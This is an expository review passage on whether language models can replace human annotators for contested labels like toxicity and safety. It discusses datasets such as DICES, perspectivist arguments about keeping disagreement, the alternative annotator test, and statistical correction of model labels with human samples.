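The part they used, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. All 123 raters, who lived in the United States, judged the last reply in every conversation by answering 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political positions and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the reply counts as unsafe for that rater. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 judged 33% of replies unsafe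 and just over 60% safe, and were unsure about the rest. A larger companion set, DICES-990, has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from India and the United States.

DICES is useful here because it records every vote along with the rater's gender, age group and ethnicity. It also shows that labels depend heavily on whose judgement a project takes as the standard. In DICES-350, a safety expert's label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of the conversations, nearly always because the expert called a reply unsafe and the majority called it safe.

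Amin and colleagues asked 16 models to estimate what percentage of people in various groups would call a reply unsafe. All 16 models' estimates became less accurate as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Estimates were also generally less accurate for less common groups, such as Black raters compared with white raters.

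Some of the increase in error for narrower groups may come from noise in the reference values. The final pool had 23 Black and 22 Latino raters, and only some of them were women with degrees. If a third of a group would call a reply unsafe, the average of ten raters' judgements has a variance of about 0.022 around the group's true share, compared with 0.002 for all 104 raters. The error measure in *From Fallback to Frontline* does not subtract this noise, so a model can seem to get worse just because the group of raters is smaller.

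Noise can't account for everything, though. There were almost as many Black raters as white ones, yet the models estimated Black raters' judgements less accurately. Several models also became more accurate as the group narrowed from Gen Z to Gen Z men to Gen Z men with no more than a high-school education. Amin and colleagues suggest that young men are well represented in training data. The number of demographic labels used to define a group is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will estimate its views.

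A model can also have a small error without being able to tell groups apart. If women and men mostly agree, a model that gives the same answer for both will do well on each. Bang and colleagues found that in US polls, using the whole population's result as the estimate for men or for women was as accurate as polling 179 people from that group. Asking the best model about the group directly was only as accurate as polling 34.

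Amin and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the toxicity comments. They calculated the correlation, across comments, between the true difference in two groups' shares and the difference that people or models estimated. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimated differences rise and fall exactly with the true ones, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

Human guessers estimating their own group's judgements scored 0.31 on the differences between men and non-binary people, and got the direction right on 68% of comments. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3, both at 32 billion parameters, scored only 0.05 and 0.07. Of the 19 models, only GPT-5.1 at low to moderate reasoning effort came close to the human guessers. People and the best models did about equally well on the differences between women and men. No human guessers or models could predict the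 differences between women and non-binary people. Amin and colleagues attribute this to the two groups largely agreeing.

The human lead is evidence against using a model for every group, but 0.31 is still a weak correlation. The non-binary reference is rough because only about 15 non-binary participants rated each comment directly. If the true share is 50%, an average of 15 answers is typically off by about 13 points. That noise makes the differences hard for both people and models to predict, so it does not explain why people did better.

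### When reasoning replaces the group with a rule

Amin and colleagues found that having a model write out its reasoning before answering often made its estimates worse, especially for non-binary people. They read the reasoning from Qwen3 and GPT-5.4 models and found the same pattern across models and comments. The task was to estimate what share of a group would call the comment toxic, but the reasoning shifted to whether the comment met the definition of toxicity.

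One comment included the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH". In its reasoning, Qwen3 32B noted that the insult was directed at men, concluded that "non-binary people aren't the target here", and estimated that 42% of them would find the comment toxic, but 89% did. The participants presumably reacted to the comment's hostility, whoever it was aimed at. The model applied a rule about targets that might belong in a codebook, although it had been asked to estimate how people would respond.

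This drift tended to lower the estimates, so whether it helped depended on the model's estimate without reasoning. Qwen3 8B gave an average estimate of 79% without reasoning when the true average was 63%, and reasoning reduced its error. Qwen3 32B averaged 61% without reasoning and GPT-5.4 nano 59%, and reasoning increased their errors. Amin and colleagues describe this interpretation of the reasoning as preliminary and expect the effect may change as models improve. For now, a team that uses reasoning should check whether the model is still answering the question about the group.

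Earlier stages of training also affect a model's estimates. A base model has learned only to continue text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and respond safely. Amin and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of several models on estimating how women would judge the comments.

| | Average bias, base | Average bias, post-trained | Variance, base | Variance, post-trained |
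|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 0.9 points | 9.8 points | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| Ministral 3 14B (Mistral) | 1.7 points | 9.2 points | 0.008 | 0.0005 |

The bias columns show only the size of each bias, not its direction. Post-training made the answers far more consistent but generally moved their average further from the truth. Amin and colleagues suggest that safety training may pull estimates towards caution, though the comparison can't confirm it. A single estimate from a post-trained model still had a smaller total error than one from a base model, because the base models' answers varied so widely.

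The base models' low bias does not show that they judged individual comments accurately. Amin and colleagues averaged the signed errors over all comments, so a model that guesses 30 points too high on one comment and 30 points too low on another has an average bias of zero. The fall in variance is a more reliable result, but a team that judges a model by whether it repeats its answers will see a large improvement after post-training even if the answers have become less accurate on average.

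### Stable errors, averages and consent

Amin and colleagues accept that a model can settle on a wrong estimate and keep returning it. Collecting more answers from the model does not correct the error. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) warn that a large simulated sample can look precise but still be biased. They propose calculating how many real people a model's answers are equivalent to and limiting the simulated sample accordingly. Without that limit, a thousand simulated women would produce a very narrow margin of error around a figure that may be 20 points off.

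Asking several models helps only a little because they often make the same mistakes, so two models can agree on an estimate and both be wrong. In the surveys studied by Bang and colleagues, all sixteen models combined were as useful as 25 respondents, and the best model alone was as useful as 23. When the best model missed a share by more than five points, the second best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Strimling and colleagues found similar shared errors in estimates of social norms. Participants rated reading in church as fairly appropriate, perhaps because they thought of hymns and scripture, while three of the four models rated it much lower.

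Direct answers from people are the best protection against error, and even a few can help a lot. When Bang and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 the real result for the whole population and asked it to estimate the results for twenty groups, its estimates became as useful as answers from 163 respondents per group, up from 27. That improvement depended on a survey of real people. Similarly, the finding that a model can replace three to five women relies on answers from more than fifty women per comment.

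Even a perfect average leaves out much of the disagreement. The share of "yes" answers to a yes-or-no question gives the group's overall split, but the toxicity scale had five steps. If 30% chose "toxic" or "very toxic", the other 70% could be undecided or could find the comment healthy. The average also doesn't show who disagrees. A figure of 30% could mean that opinion divides in the same way throughout the group, or that 80% of one community object, along with 20% of everyone else. In the second case, that community would make up a sixth of the group, and the total would not show that most of its members object.

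Amin and colleagues regard estimating the average as a first step, since a model that gets the average wrong is unlikely to get the rest of the distribution right. Matching the full spread of answers, or simulating an individual member, is harder and needs its own tests. If a project converts every estimated share below 50% to "not toxic", it discards the 30% minority that the estimate preserved, just as a majority vote would.

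Predicting a group's answers accurately also does not settle who should decide, or whether the group has a claim to be asked. Suppose a platform wants a rule on insults aimed at non-binary people, and a model predicts their average judgement to within a point. The platform would know their average view without having asked any of them, and they would have had no chance to object to the question or explain their answers. Amin and colleagues accept that in high-stakes decisions the people affected may need to take part directly, even where a model would be the better estimator. Duan and colleagues likewise say they do not advocate replacing a group's own answers with outsiders' guesses.

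## The case that disagreement is part of the data

Most projects ask for a single label for each item. Researchers who call their approach perspectivism think this is wrong for contested tasks, whether the label comes from a person, a vote or a model. They consider the distribution of labels to be the result, and think a single label reports it inaccurately. A project that instead asks what share of women would call a comment toxic gets an answer that includes the women in the minority.

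### Perspectivism

Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, apply this view to testing models. An accuracy score assumes that each item has one right answer. They argue that this assumption often fails, even in tasks that look objective, such as marking which words in a tweet are nouns. Machine translation researchers dropped it long ago because a sentence has many good translations, and their standard scores allow several reference translations. Basile and colleagues want researchers to treat labels the same way.

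Basile and colleagues argue that leaving contested items out of a test may produce better scores but hides what the task is really like. Other researchers prefer to test models only on items that people agree about. Gilardi and colleagues, for example, scored ChatGPT on texts that both human annotators had labelled alike.

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect many labels per item but may still combine them into one, while strong perspectivists keep every label through training and testing. In one study the paper mentions, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. This supports the weak version better than the strong one, because a patient either has the condition or doesn't.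 The disagreement shows that the gold labels are uncertain, not that several diagnoses are right.

The strong version fits hate speech better. In *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) surveyed datasets that keep individual labels and found that more than half concern hate speech or similar language. For one of them, three Muslim immigrants in the United Kingdom and three researchers with Western backgrounds labelled 1,120 tweets about Brexit. When each group votes together against the other, the result is a tie, and with one more researcher the immigrants would lose every time. Because the dataset keeps the labels separate, researchers could train models on each group's perspective.

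In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) go further and argue that researchers should treat disagreement as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), not just as a useful signal. Someone who keeps disagreement only because it improves a model can drop it once it stops doing so, which Xu and colleagues want to rule out.

Their main concern is the data that companies use to train chatbots, in which people choose between two answers. In one example, the question was whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One annotator preferred the answer that said no, and another preferred the one that left the question open. Neither choice looks like a mistake, but major public datasets of this kind hold either one annotator's choice or a single combined label.

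*GrowLoop* (2026) describes a test that allows more than one right answer. A fixed panel of experts rated conversational replies and were unanimous on only about half. An annotator who cares about emotional support may find a short reply cold, while one who cares about personal boundaries may find it suitably restrained. When experts disagree for reasons like these, a system only has to fall within the range of reasonable human opinions, though someone still has to decide which opinions are reasonable.

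### How a minority reading disappears

Suppose a project has 1,000 comments, and 30% of people would call each of them offensive. The project could ask ten randomly chosen people about each comment and keep either all their votes or only the majority label, or it could use a model instead.

The loss of disagreement begins when the team chooses a model. Suppose one candidate answers "offensive" 1.5% of the time and another does so 30% of the time, as people do. The team scores both against gold labels from earlier majority votes on similar comments. If ten people voted on each comment and ties count as "not offensive", about 95% of the gold labels are "not offensive". The first model then scores 94% and the second 68%. The first model also scores higher against individual people's labels, by 69% to 58%.

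This way of choosing is common. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) observe that early studies justified using models as judges mainly by showing that their scores correlate with human scores. They also cite evidence that such correlations can look too high when people are uncertain.

A score that compares distributions would reverse the choice. Basile and colleagues discuss cross-entropy:

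−Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of people who choose label i and qᵢ is the probability the model gives it. Lower is better. The model that answers as people do scores 0.88 bits and the other scores 1.83. In a 2021 competition on five datasets, models that took disagreement into account had the best cross-entropy in nearly all cases. That is roughly what one would expect, because cross-entropy rewards a model for predicting the spread. But a team can only use this score if it has several people's labels for each item.

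Once the team has chosen the first model, running it repeatedly adds little. Two runs agree 97% of the time, the same rate Gilardi and colleagues reported for ChatGPT at a low temperature. The 1.5% is an invented figure, and real models differ in how much their answers vary.

| | Votes of ten people | Majority of the ten | Ten runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on record | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
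| "Offensive" labels | 3,000 (30%) | 47 (4.7%) | 150 (1.5%) |
| Comments with at least one "offensive" label | 972 | 47 | 140 |

The majority called 47 comments offensive only because those comments happened to get panels in which at least six people objected. It is equally arbitrary which 140 comments got an isolated "offensive" label from the model. If the project keeps only the majority label from the ten runs, all 1,000 comments become "not offensive", and nothing in the dataset suggests that anyone would object to them.

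Majority voting already removes most minority interpretations, so a model is not much worse than human annotators if only the final labels are compared. But a project that takes a vote among human annotators has their individual votes and can go back to them. HelpSteer2, a dataset for training chatbots, originally included only the average of five annotators' scores. Xu and colleagues report that an update now includes the individual scores, so other researchers can study where the annotators disagreed and why.

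A team that uses only a model can't tell which readings are missing, because it has no human answers to compare with the model's. It can hire annotators later, but it would then pay for the annotation it was trying to avoid.

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) takes the term "retrievability" from Bowker and Star's work on classification. It means keeping the voices of the people who did the classifying, so that others can revisit their decisions. Averages and majority votes make those voices hard to retrieve, and if a model does all the labelling, there are no annotators' voices to retrieve.

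Replacing annotators also loses information about disagreement in projects that collect only one label per comment. If a randomly chosen person labels each of the 1,000 comments, about 300 of the labels will be "offensive". Those labels don't show which comments are contested, but together they reflect the 30% of people who find such comments offensive, and a classifier can learn from them that people disagree about comments like these. One run of the model would produce only about 15 "offensive" labels.

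### Quality filters that remove dissenters

Crowdsourcing projects need to remove spammers. One way is to drop annotators who often disagree with the rest, which removes their votes before anyone counts them.

In the example, suppose the same 30 people in a pool of 100 always object. On these comments, each of them agrees with a randomly chosen other annotator 29% of the time, while everyone else does so 70% of the time. A rule that removes annotators with agreement below 50% removes all 30. Average agreement then rises from 58% to 100%, which looks like better data, but even the raw votes no longer include any "offensive" labels. The effect is milder if the dataset has many uncontested comments, because the objectors agree with everyone else on those.

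Fleisig and colleagues think part of the problem is that people confuse two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but isn't necessarily prejudiced. Someone from the community that a comment is about may understand it better than the average annotator. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which practitioners could not tell minority opinions from the labels of annotators who had ignored the instructions.

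They recommend filters that don't depend on agreement with other annotators. A project can repeat items to check whether each person answers consistently, set several rounds of qualification tests, or add control items so clear that no reasonable person would disagree. Frenda and colleagues describe a similar method that judges annotators only on objective terms inserted into a subjective task. These checks should catch people who click at random, but they are less likely to catch someone who understands the easy items and misreads the difficult ones.

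### Reasons that do not fit the labels

Even a complete set of votes doesn't show why people voted as they did. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied what annotators write when a safety task gives them a comment box. They recruited 637 people on Prolific to judge 1,000 pairs of prompts and the AI-generated images they produced. The pairs came from a collection of prompts that people had designed to provoke harmful images. Annotators rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it, and chose reasons from a list covering bias, violence and sexual content. They also left 5,372 optional comments.

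Many comments didn't fit the list. Some annotators judged the prompt and the image separately, although their instructions were to focus on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." A single safety label for the pair can't record both judgements. Others found distorted faces disturbing or saw them as a sign of pain, whereas developers usually treat distortion as an image quality problem. One annotator wrote about an image with red paint, "Scary without knowing it is paint. Most would assume blood." Annotators mentioned fear more often than any other emotion. They mentioned it most for violent images and second most for images they had not marked as harmful.

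On average, annotators also rated images as more harmful to others than to themselves. If a task asks only whether an image is harmful, two people with the same opinion of it can give different labels because one is thinking of other viewers.

The comments don't represent all annotators equally. Annotators commented on about 17% of the pairs they rated, but a third of the annotators never commented, while 90 left more than 20 comments each. Wang and colleagues estimated that 24% of the comments expressed a moral sentiment. This figure is rough because it comes from GPT-4o, which did poorly when they tested it on posts that trained people had labelled. They used a model because moral coding requires trained annotators, and they acknowledge that they therefore couldn't check agreement among several annotators.

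Annotators may also consider the consequences of their labels. In an experiment that Fleisig and colleagues cite, some annotators judged whether an outfit broke a dress code, and others judged only whether it had the features that the code prohibited. Annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it had those features. A project that used labels of the features to enforce the code would therefore punish more people than its annotators would have chosen to.

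A model can also write comments, and some might point out real gaps in the label scheme. But they wouldn't show that the paint had frightened any viewer.

### Measurement and participation

Perspectivists make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, about measurement, is that "not offensive" is an inaccurate label for a comment that 30% of people find offensive. The second, about participation, is that people affected by a system should have a say in how it works, even if a model could predict their answers.

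Better estimates can address the measurement claim. If a model reliably gave 30% for each of the 1,000 comments, its output would be a more accurate record than the majority vote. Amin and colleagues make this argument for using models.

No improvement in a model's accuracy can answer the objection that replacing annotators takes away their participation. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Díaz and colleagues (2024) reviewed proposals to replace human participants with AI in technology development, psychology and user research, with the aim of cutting costs and making data more diverse. They argue that these proposals conflict with the values behind working with human participants, which include representation, inclusion and understanding. Similarly, a perfect poll could predict an election's result, but it would not justify cancelling the vote, because voters are making a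 decision as well as supplying information.

Most annotators have much less power than voters. A crowdworker who clicks "offensive" often doesn't know what the label is for and can't change the question. Replacing that person with a model takes away paid work and a data point, but hardly any influence. Fleisig and colleagues describe participatory projects in which people help define the problem and evaluate the result, and they warn that pressure to collect data quickly discourages this. They also note that repeatedly asking minority groups for their opinions can burden them without improving the service they get.

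The participation argument therefore supports involving affected people in writing the codebook more strongly than it supports paying them for 10,000 labels. A platform could consult eight members of a community about the platform's rules and use a model to estimate the community's opinion of individual comments. The eight would have a real say in the rules, although they would be too few to measure what the community thinks. The argument is weak if the labels don't affect anyone in particular, such as when a historian sorts old newspaper articles by topic.

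### Errors, unacceptable views and single decisions

Perspectivists accept their critics' point that some dissent is just error, but think that error accounts for a minority of cases. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. Xu and colleagues concede that error remains difficult to distinguish from genuine disagreement, even when annotators explain their labels, and Cabitza and colleagues list this as an open problem.

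Accidental errors matter more when the minority is small. If people click the wrong button 5% of the time, a measured share of 30% corresponds to a true share of about 28%, so the minority reading remains. But a measured share of 5% could consist entirely of wrong clicks.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, 100 people judged whether the statement that technological advances generally come in waves implies that advances in electronics do. Of these, 82 said that it does, 17 said that it leaves the question open, and one said that it contradicts the claim. The 17 have a good case, because what is generally true of technology need not be true of electronics. The one vote for contradiction is probably a mistake, and without an explanation there is little reason to treat it as a different interpretation of the statement.

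Another reply is that some sincerely held views should not influence a system. On a hate-speech task, the minority may include people who see nothing wrong with racial slurs. Fleisig and colleagues agree that tasks need limits. Annotators may reasonably label a painting of a bird as "painting" or "bird", but not as "cat". They want projects to state these limits openly, because a majority vote also sets limits but doesn't require anyone to defend them.

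Weak perspectivism can meet the objection because keeping a vote on record doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Strong perspectivists, however, train models on the votes they keep, so they have to decide which ones count. Treating variation as an end in itself raises the same problem. Xu and colleagues define human label variation as legitimate disagreement, so they need a way to decide which disagreement is legitimate.

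Many systems need a single decision, such as whether a platform removes a comment or leaves it up. Xu and colleagues compare this with a court, which issues one binding ruling and publishes the dissenting opinions with it. The comparison is only partly apt, because a dissenting opinion includes reasons that a record of a 30% minority vote lacks. Fleisig and colleagues add that changing the output can sometimes resolve the conflict. If one annotator prefers a chatbot's answer because it is concise and another prefers a different answer because it avoids discrimination, a third answer could be concise and avoid discrimination.

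Keeping the distribution of annotators' answers also helps when a site needs a single decision on each comment, because the site can choose its own limit. A majority label fixes the limit at 50% for every site. A children's site might instead remove any comment that 20% of people would find offensive, while a debate forum might set its limit at 60%. With accurate estimates of these shares, the children's site would remove all 1,000 comments in the example and the forum would keep them all.

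Accurately estimating the share of people who would choose each label is expensive. Cabitza and colleagues suggest using at least 12 raters for a yes-or-no question to get statistically significant majorities. At the 2023 prices that Gilardi and colleagues reported, 12 crowdworkers for each of 1,000 comments would cost about $1,100, while one model label for each would cost less than $3. A research team could afford the crowdworkers for a test set of that size. For a million comments, the crowdworkers would cost about $1.1 million and the model less than $3,000.

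## The case for replacing people only after a test, with correction

Some statisticians and social scientists would let a model replace annotators on two conditions. People must label a sample of the items so researchers can check whether the model is good enough for the task. Researchers must then use a human-labelled sample to correct any figure they calculate from the model's labels. This is stricter than outright replacement, but it doesn't require the many labels per item that perspectivists want.

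Common practice falls well short of testing a model before it replaces people and then correcting for its errors. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label texts for social research. Of these, 85 recommended using the models, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 didn't discuss validating them.

### The alternative annotator test

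An accuracy score doesn't show by itself whether a model can replace anyone. A score of 60% could be poor on an easy task and as good as any person's on a hard one. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the model with individual annotators. Their test, the alt-test for short, measures whether a model represents a group of annotators at least as well as one of the group's own members does. It has six steps:

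1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and so does the model.
2. The researchers set one annotator aside. For each item, they calculate what share of the remaining annotators chose the model's label, and what share chose the absent annotator's label.
3. Whoever has the larger share wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both. The model's score is the share of items it wins, and the annotator's score is the share that he or she wins.
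4. The researchers subtract an allowance from the annotator's score, because the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A t-test then checks whether the model's score is significantly higher than what remains.
5. The researchers repeat this for every annotator, with a stricter significance threshold to make up for running several tests.
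6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three crowdworkers and a model label 100 comments. The test sets one worker aside and compares how closely that worker and the model match the other two. They tie on 80 comments, the model is closer on 12, and the worker is closer on 8. Ties count for both, so the model scores 0.92 and the worker 0.88. The allowance of 0.1 lowers the worker's score to 0.78, and the gap of 0.14 is statistically significant. If the model does as well against one of the other two workers, it passes.

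The result depends a lot on the allowance. With three experts and an allowance of 0.2, a model would pass even if it were closer on only 5 comments and each expert were closer on 15. Calderon and colleagues tried a range of allowances with four models. Below 0.05, every model failed on nine of the ten datasets, and above 0.3 nearly every model passed on nearly all of them. Calderon and colleagues accept any allowance that researchers can justify, for instance by how much annotation costs or how serious mistakes would be. A model that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but may still label less well than a person.

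On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, passed at the suggested allowances. On one of those nine, no model passed until the prompt included four labelled examples. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On replies to young queer people seeking support, all the models passed on whether a reply was sensitive, and all failed on four of the other nine questions. Current models would probably pass more often, but the variation between questions is a good reason to test each one separately.

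The test's scoring is a problem for contested items because a model can get a perfect score without ever giving a minority reading. Calderon and colleagues prove that when annotators choose among categories, a model that always gives the majority label matches or beats the left-out annotator on every item. The model ties when that annotator voted with the majority and wins when they dissented, because the majority label then has more support among the other annotators.

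If three randomly chosen annotators label comments that 30% of people would call offensive, a model that never answers "offensive" wins or ties against an annotator on about 97% of the comments, while a model that answers "offensive" 30% of the time, as people do, wins or ties on only 88%. A similar problem appeared in the real data. Experts who rated the consistency of summaries gave the top score 89% of the time, and the best result went to Mistral 7B, a small model that also gave the top score to nearly everything.

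For tasks such as labeling hate speech, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to comments that only one annotator flagged, to annotators from minority groups, or to particular labels. Each adjustment requires researchers to decide in advance which minority readings matter. Calderon and colleagues also recommend developing other methods for subjective tasks that test whether a model can represent a range of opinions.

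### Joining a panel without changing its agreement

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that does not reward a model for agreeing with the majority. The test replaces each member of a human panel with the model, one at a time, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha after each replacement. If the model labels like one more person, alpha should barely change. A model that agreed with the majority too often would raise alpha, and the model fails if alpha rises or falls too much.

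To decide how much change in alpha to tolerate, the researchers have two separate human panels label the same items. The margin is the difference between the panels' alphas, or a fixed fraction of it. The researchers then draw many random samples of items, calculate alpha with and without the model, and run two one-sided tests to check that the average change lies inside the margin in both directions. An ordinary significance test would not show this, because finding no difference might only mean that the sample was too small.

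GPT-4o mini passed the test when it rated films and failed when it judged whether statements about COVID-19 were true. Neither result is very informative, because the people on these panels hardly agreed with one another.

| | Film ratings | Truth of statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in the panel | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, model replaces one person | 0.199 | 0.100 |
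| Alpha, random labels replace one person | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |

Even random labels lowered alpha only slightly. Replacing one person in 43 can't change it much, since the effect shrinks as the panel grows. The model failed on the statements because alpha varied widely from sample to sample, although the average change was tiny. On the film ratings, the p-values also tended to fall as the researchers drew more random samples from the same data, which takes more computing but adds no new evidence.

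On the statements, the model avoided "true" and "false" and kept to the middle of the scale, unlike the people it replaced, yet alpha changed by only 0.002. Alpha can therefore miss a noticeable difference in the spread of a model's answers when the panel's overall agreement stays about the same.

### Same texts, different findings

Both tests assess one model with one set of instructions. Another team could reasonably choose a different model or word the instructions differently, and get different labels for the same texts.

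In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under twelve task designs. The definitions stayed the same. The designs differed only in whether the model answered the two questions together or separately, which question came first, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

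When Reiter and colleagues ran the same model and design three times, the labels matched closely, with a median agreement of 0.91 on a chance-corrected scale like alpha's. When the same model was used with different designs, agreement fell to 0.76. The estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and design. An ordinary margin of error for 3,000 tweets is about 1.7 percentage points, but it rose to 17.7 once they included the variation between runs, designs and models.

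People are sensitive to design too. In an earlier experiment, annotators had labelled the same tweets under five versions of the task.

| Standard deviation of the estimated share, in percentage points | People, five versions | Models, six designs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3.3 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Hate speech | 2.7 | 5.1 | 1.9 |

The table leaves out the designs that requested a confidence score, because nobody had asked people for one. The comparison is still rough, because the human and model versions differed. A bigger problem for anyone who hopes to pretest a task on people is that the same design change can move people and models in opposite directions. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6 points and raised the models' share by nearly 3. Showing six tweets at a time raised the hate speech estimate for three models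 and lowered it for the other four. Reiter and colleagues recommend trying at least two designs with the model that will do the labelling.

Such shifts can change what a study finds. According to *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a lenient model makes an online community look safer than it is, while a model that leans towards neutral labels makes public opinion look less polarised. A researcher who switched models midway could reverse a conclusion without changing the analysis. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reran two published studies, one of which had measured whether lessons in science and social studies improved pupils' argumentative writing. The estimated benefit depended on which of eight models scored the essays in place of the human coders.

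Baumann and colleagues did this on a much larger scale. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets and had 18 models label the texts, with five to seven prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and one on the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a model's result as wrong if only one of the two regressions showed a statistically significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

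| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm: a difference that the human labels don't show | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed difference | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of the false alarm rate and the combined rate of missed and reversed differences. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by about 40% on average.

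High accuracy reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not eliminate it. On one task, Baumann and colleagues found labels with an F1 score of 93 out of 100 that led to the wrong conclusion half the time. A comparison between groups depends on how the errors are distributed between them as well as on how many there are. Suppose two parties each publish 1,000 posts, and people would call 20% of each party's posts hostile. A model labels the first party's posts perfectly but wrongly calls another 50 of the second party's posts hostile. The model is right on 97.5% of the posts, but a study using these labels would report a statistically significant difference, 20% against 25%, that does not exist. Passing the alt-test did not guarantee correct conclusions either, since that test does not compare errors between groups.

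A dishonest researcher could easily produce a false finding by choosing which model and prompt to use. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven strongest models, the figure was 70%. Baumann and colleagues therefore want researchers to register their models and prompts in advance and to report every combination they tried.

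The error rates come from models that are no longer current, and mistakes were most common for hypotheses that were borderline even with human labels. A more important limit for contested tasks is that Baumann and colleagues first removed the items on which annotators disagreed. Their results therefore show how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions when people agree on the answer. It is not obvious what the model's labels should match when people disagree.

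### Correcting an estimate with a human sample

A random sample of human labels can show how large a model's systematic errors are on average. Suppose a model labels 10,000 comments and calls 20% of them offensive. People label a random 500 of the same comments and call 26% offensive, while the model's figure for those 500 is 21%. On the sample, the model is 5 points too low, so the researchers add 5 points to its overall figure:

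20% + (26% − 21%) = 25%

The result differs from the 26% figure from human labels alone because the sample happened to include too many comments that the model labels offensive, 21% instead of 20%. The model's labels for the other 9,500 comments reveal this imbalance, and the formula corrects for it.

The model also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the 5-point gap comes from 40 comments that only people labeled offensive and 15 that only the model did. The margin of error is then about 2.9 points, compared with 3.8 for the human sample alone. Without the model, the team would need nearly 900 human labels to get the same margin.

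The same step deals with sensitivity to the choice of model and prompt. Another model might call 35% of all comments offensive and 36% of the sample. Its corrected estimate is 35% + (26% − 36%), which is also 25%. In practice, the two corrected estimates would differ a little by chance, but both approximate the figure that people would have given for the whole collection.

Two related methods generalise this idea: prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, and design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues proposed the same year. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write the correction they share as

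Ỹᵢ = gᵢ + (Sᵢ / πᵢ)(Yᵢ − gᵢ)

In this formula, gᵢ is the model's prediction for item i and Yᵢ is the human label. Sᵢ is 1 if people labelled the item and 0 if they did not, and πᵢ is the probability of the item entering the human sample. In the example, πᵢ is 500/10,000, or 0.05, so each gap between a human label and the model's counts twenty times. The net gap of 25 comments becomes 500, which raises the model's count of offensive comments from 2,000 to 2,500, or 25%. Researchers can use the corrected values Ỹᵢ in a regression as well as an average, so the method is useful for comparisons such as the one between the two parties.

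In the simplest version of prediction-powered inference, gᵢ is the language model's label. In design-based supervised learning, researchers use the human-labeled sample to train a small statistical model that predicts the human label from the language model's output and other facts about the text, such as where it appeared. If the language model scores one party's posts too harshly, this second model can learn to correct for it.

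Both methods allow for an inaccurate language model, but they require every item to have had a known, nonzero chance of entering the human sample. If a researcher picks 500 comments because they look interesting, the gap on those comments may be very different from the gap on the rest.

### What correction costs

Baumann and colleagues tried 21 ways of combining human and model labels. Adding human labels without correcting the rest left the false alarm rate at 30% to 38%, although the significance level they used should allow only 5%. Correction brought the rate down to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but it also raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels worked best on average, but it still gave the wrong conclusion about 20% of the time.

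This is awkward for the middle position, because it suggests that most of the information comes from the human sample. But some of the uncertainty is unavoidable, because a hundred human labels are often too few to detect a modest difference. Uncorrected model labels only make the result look more certain than it is.

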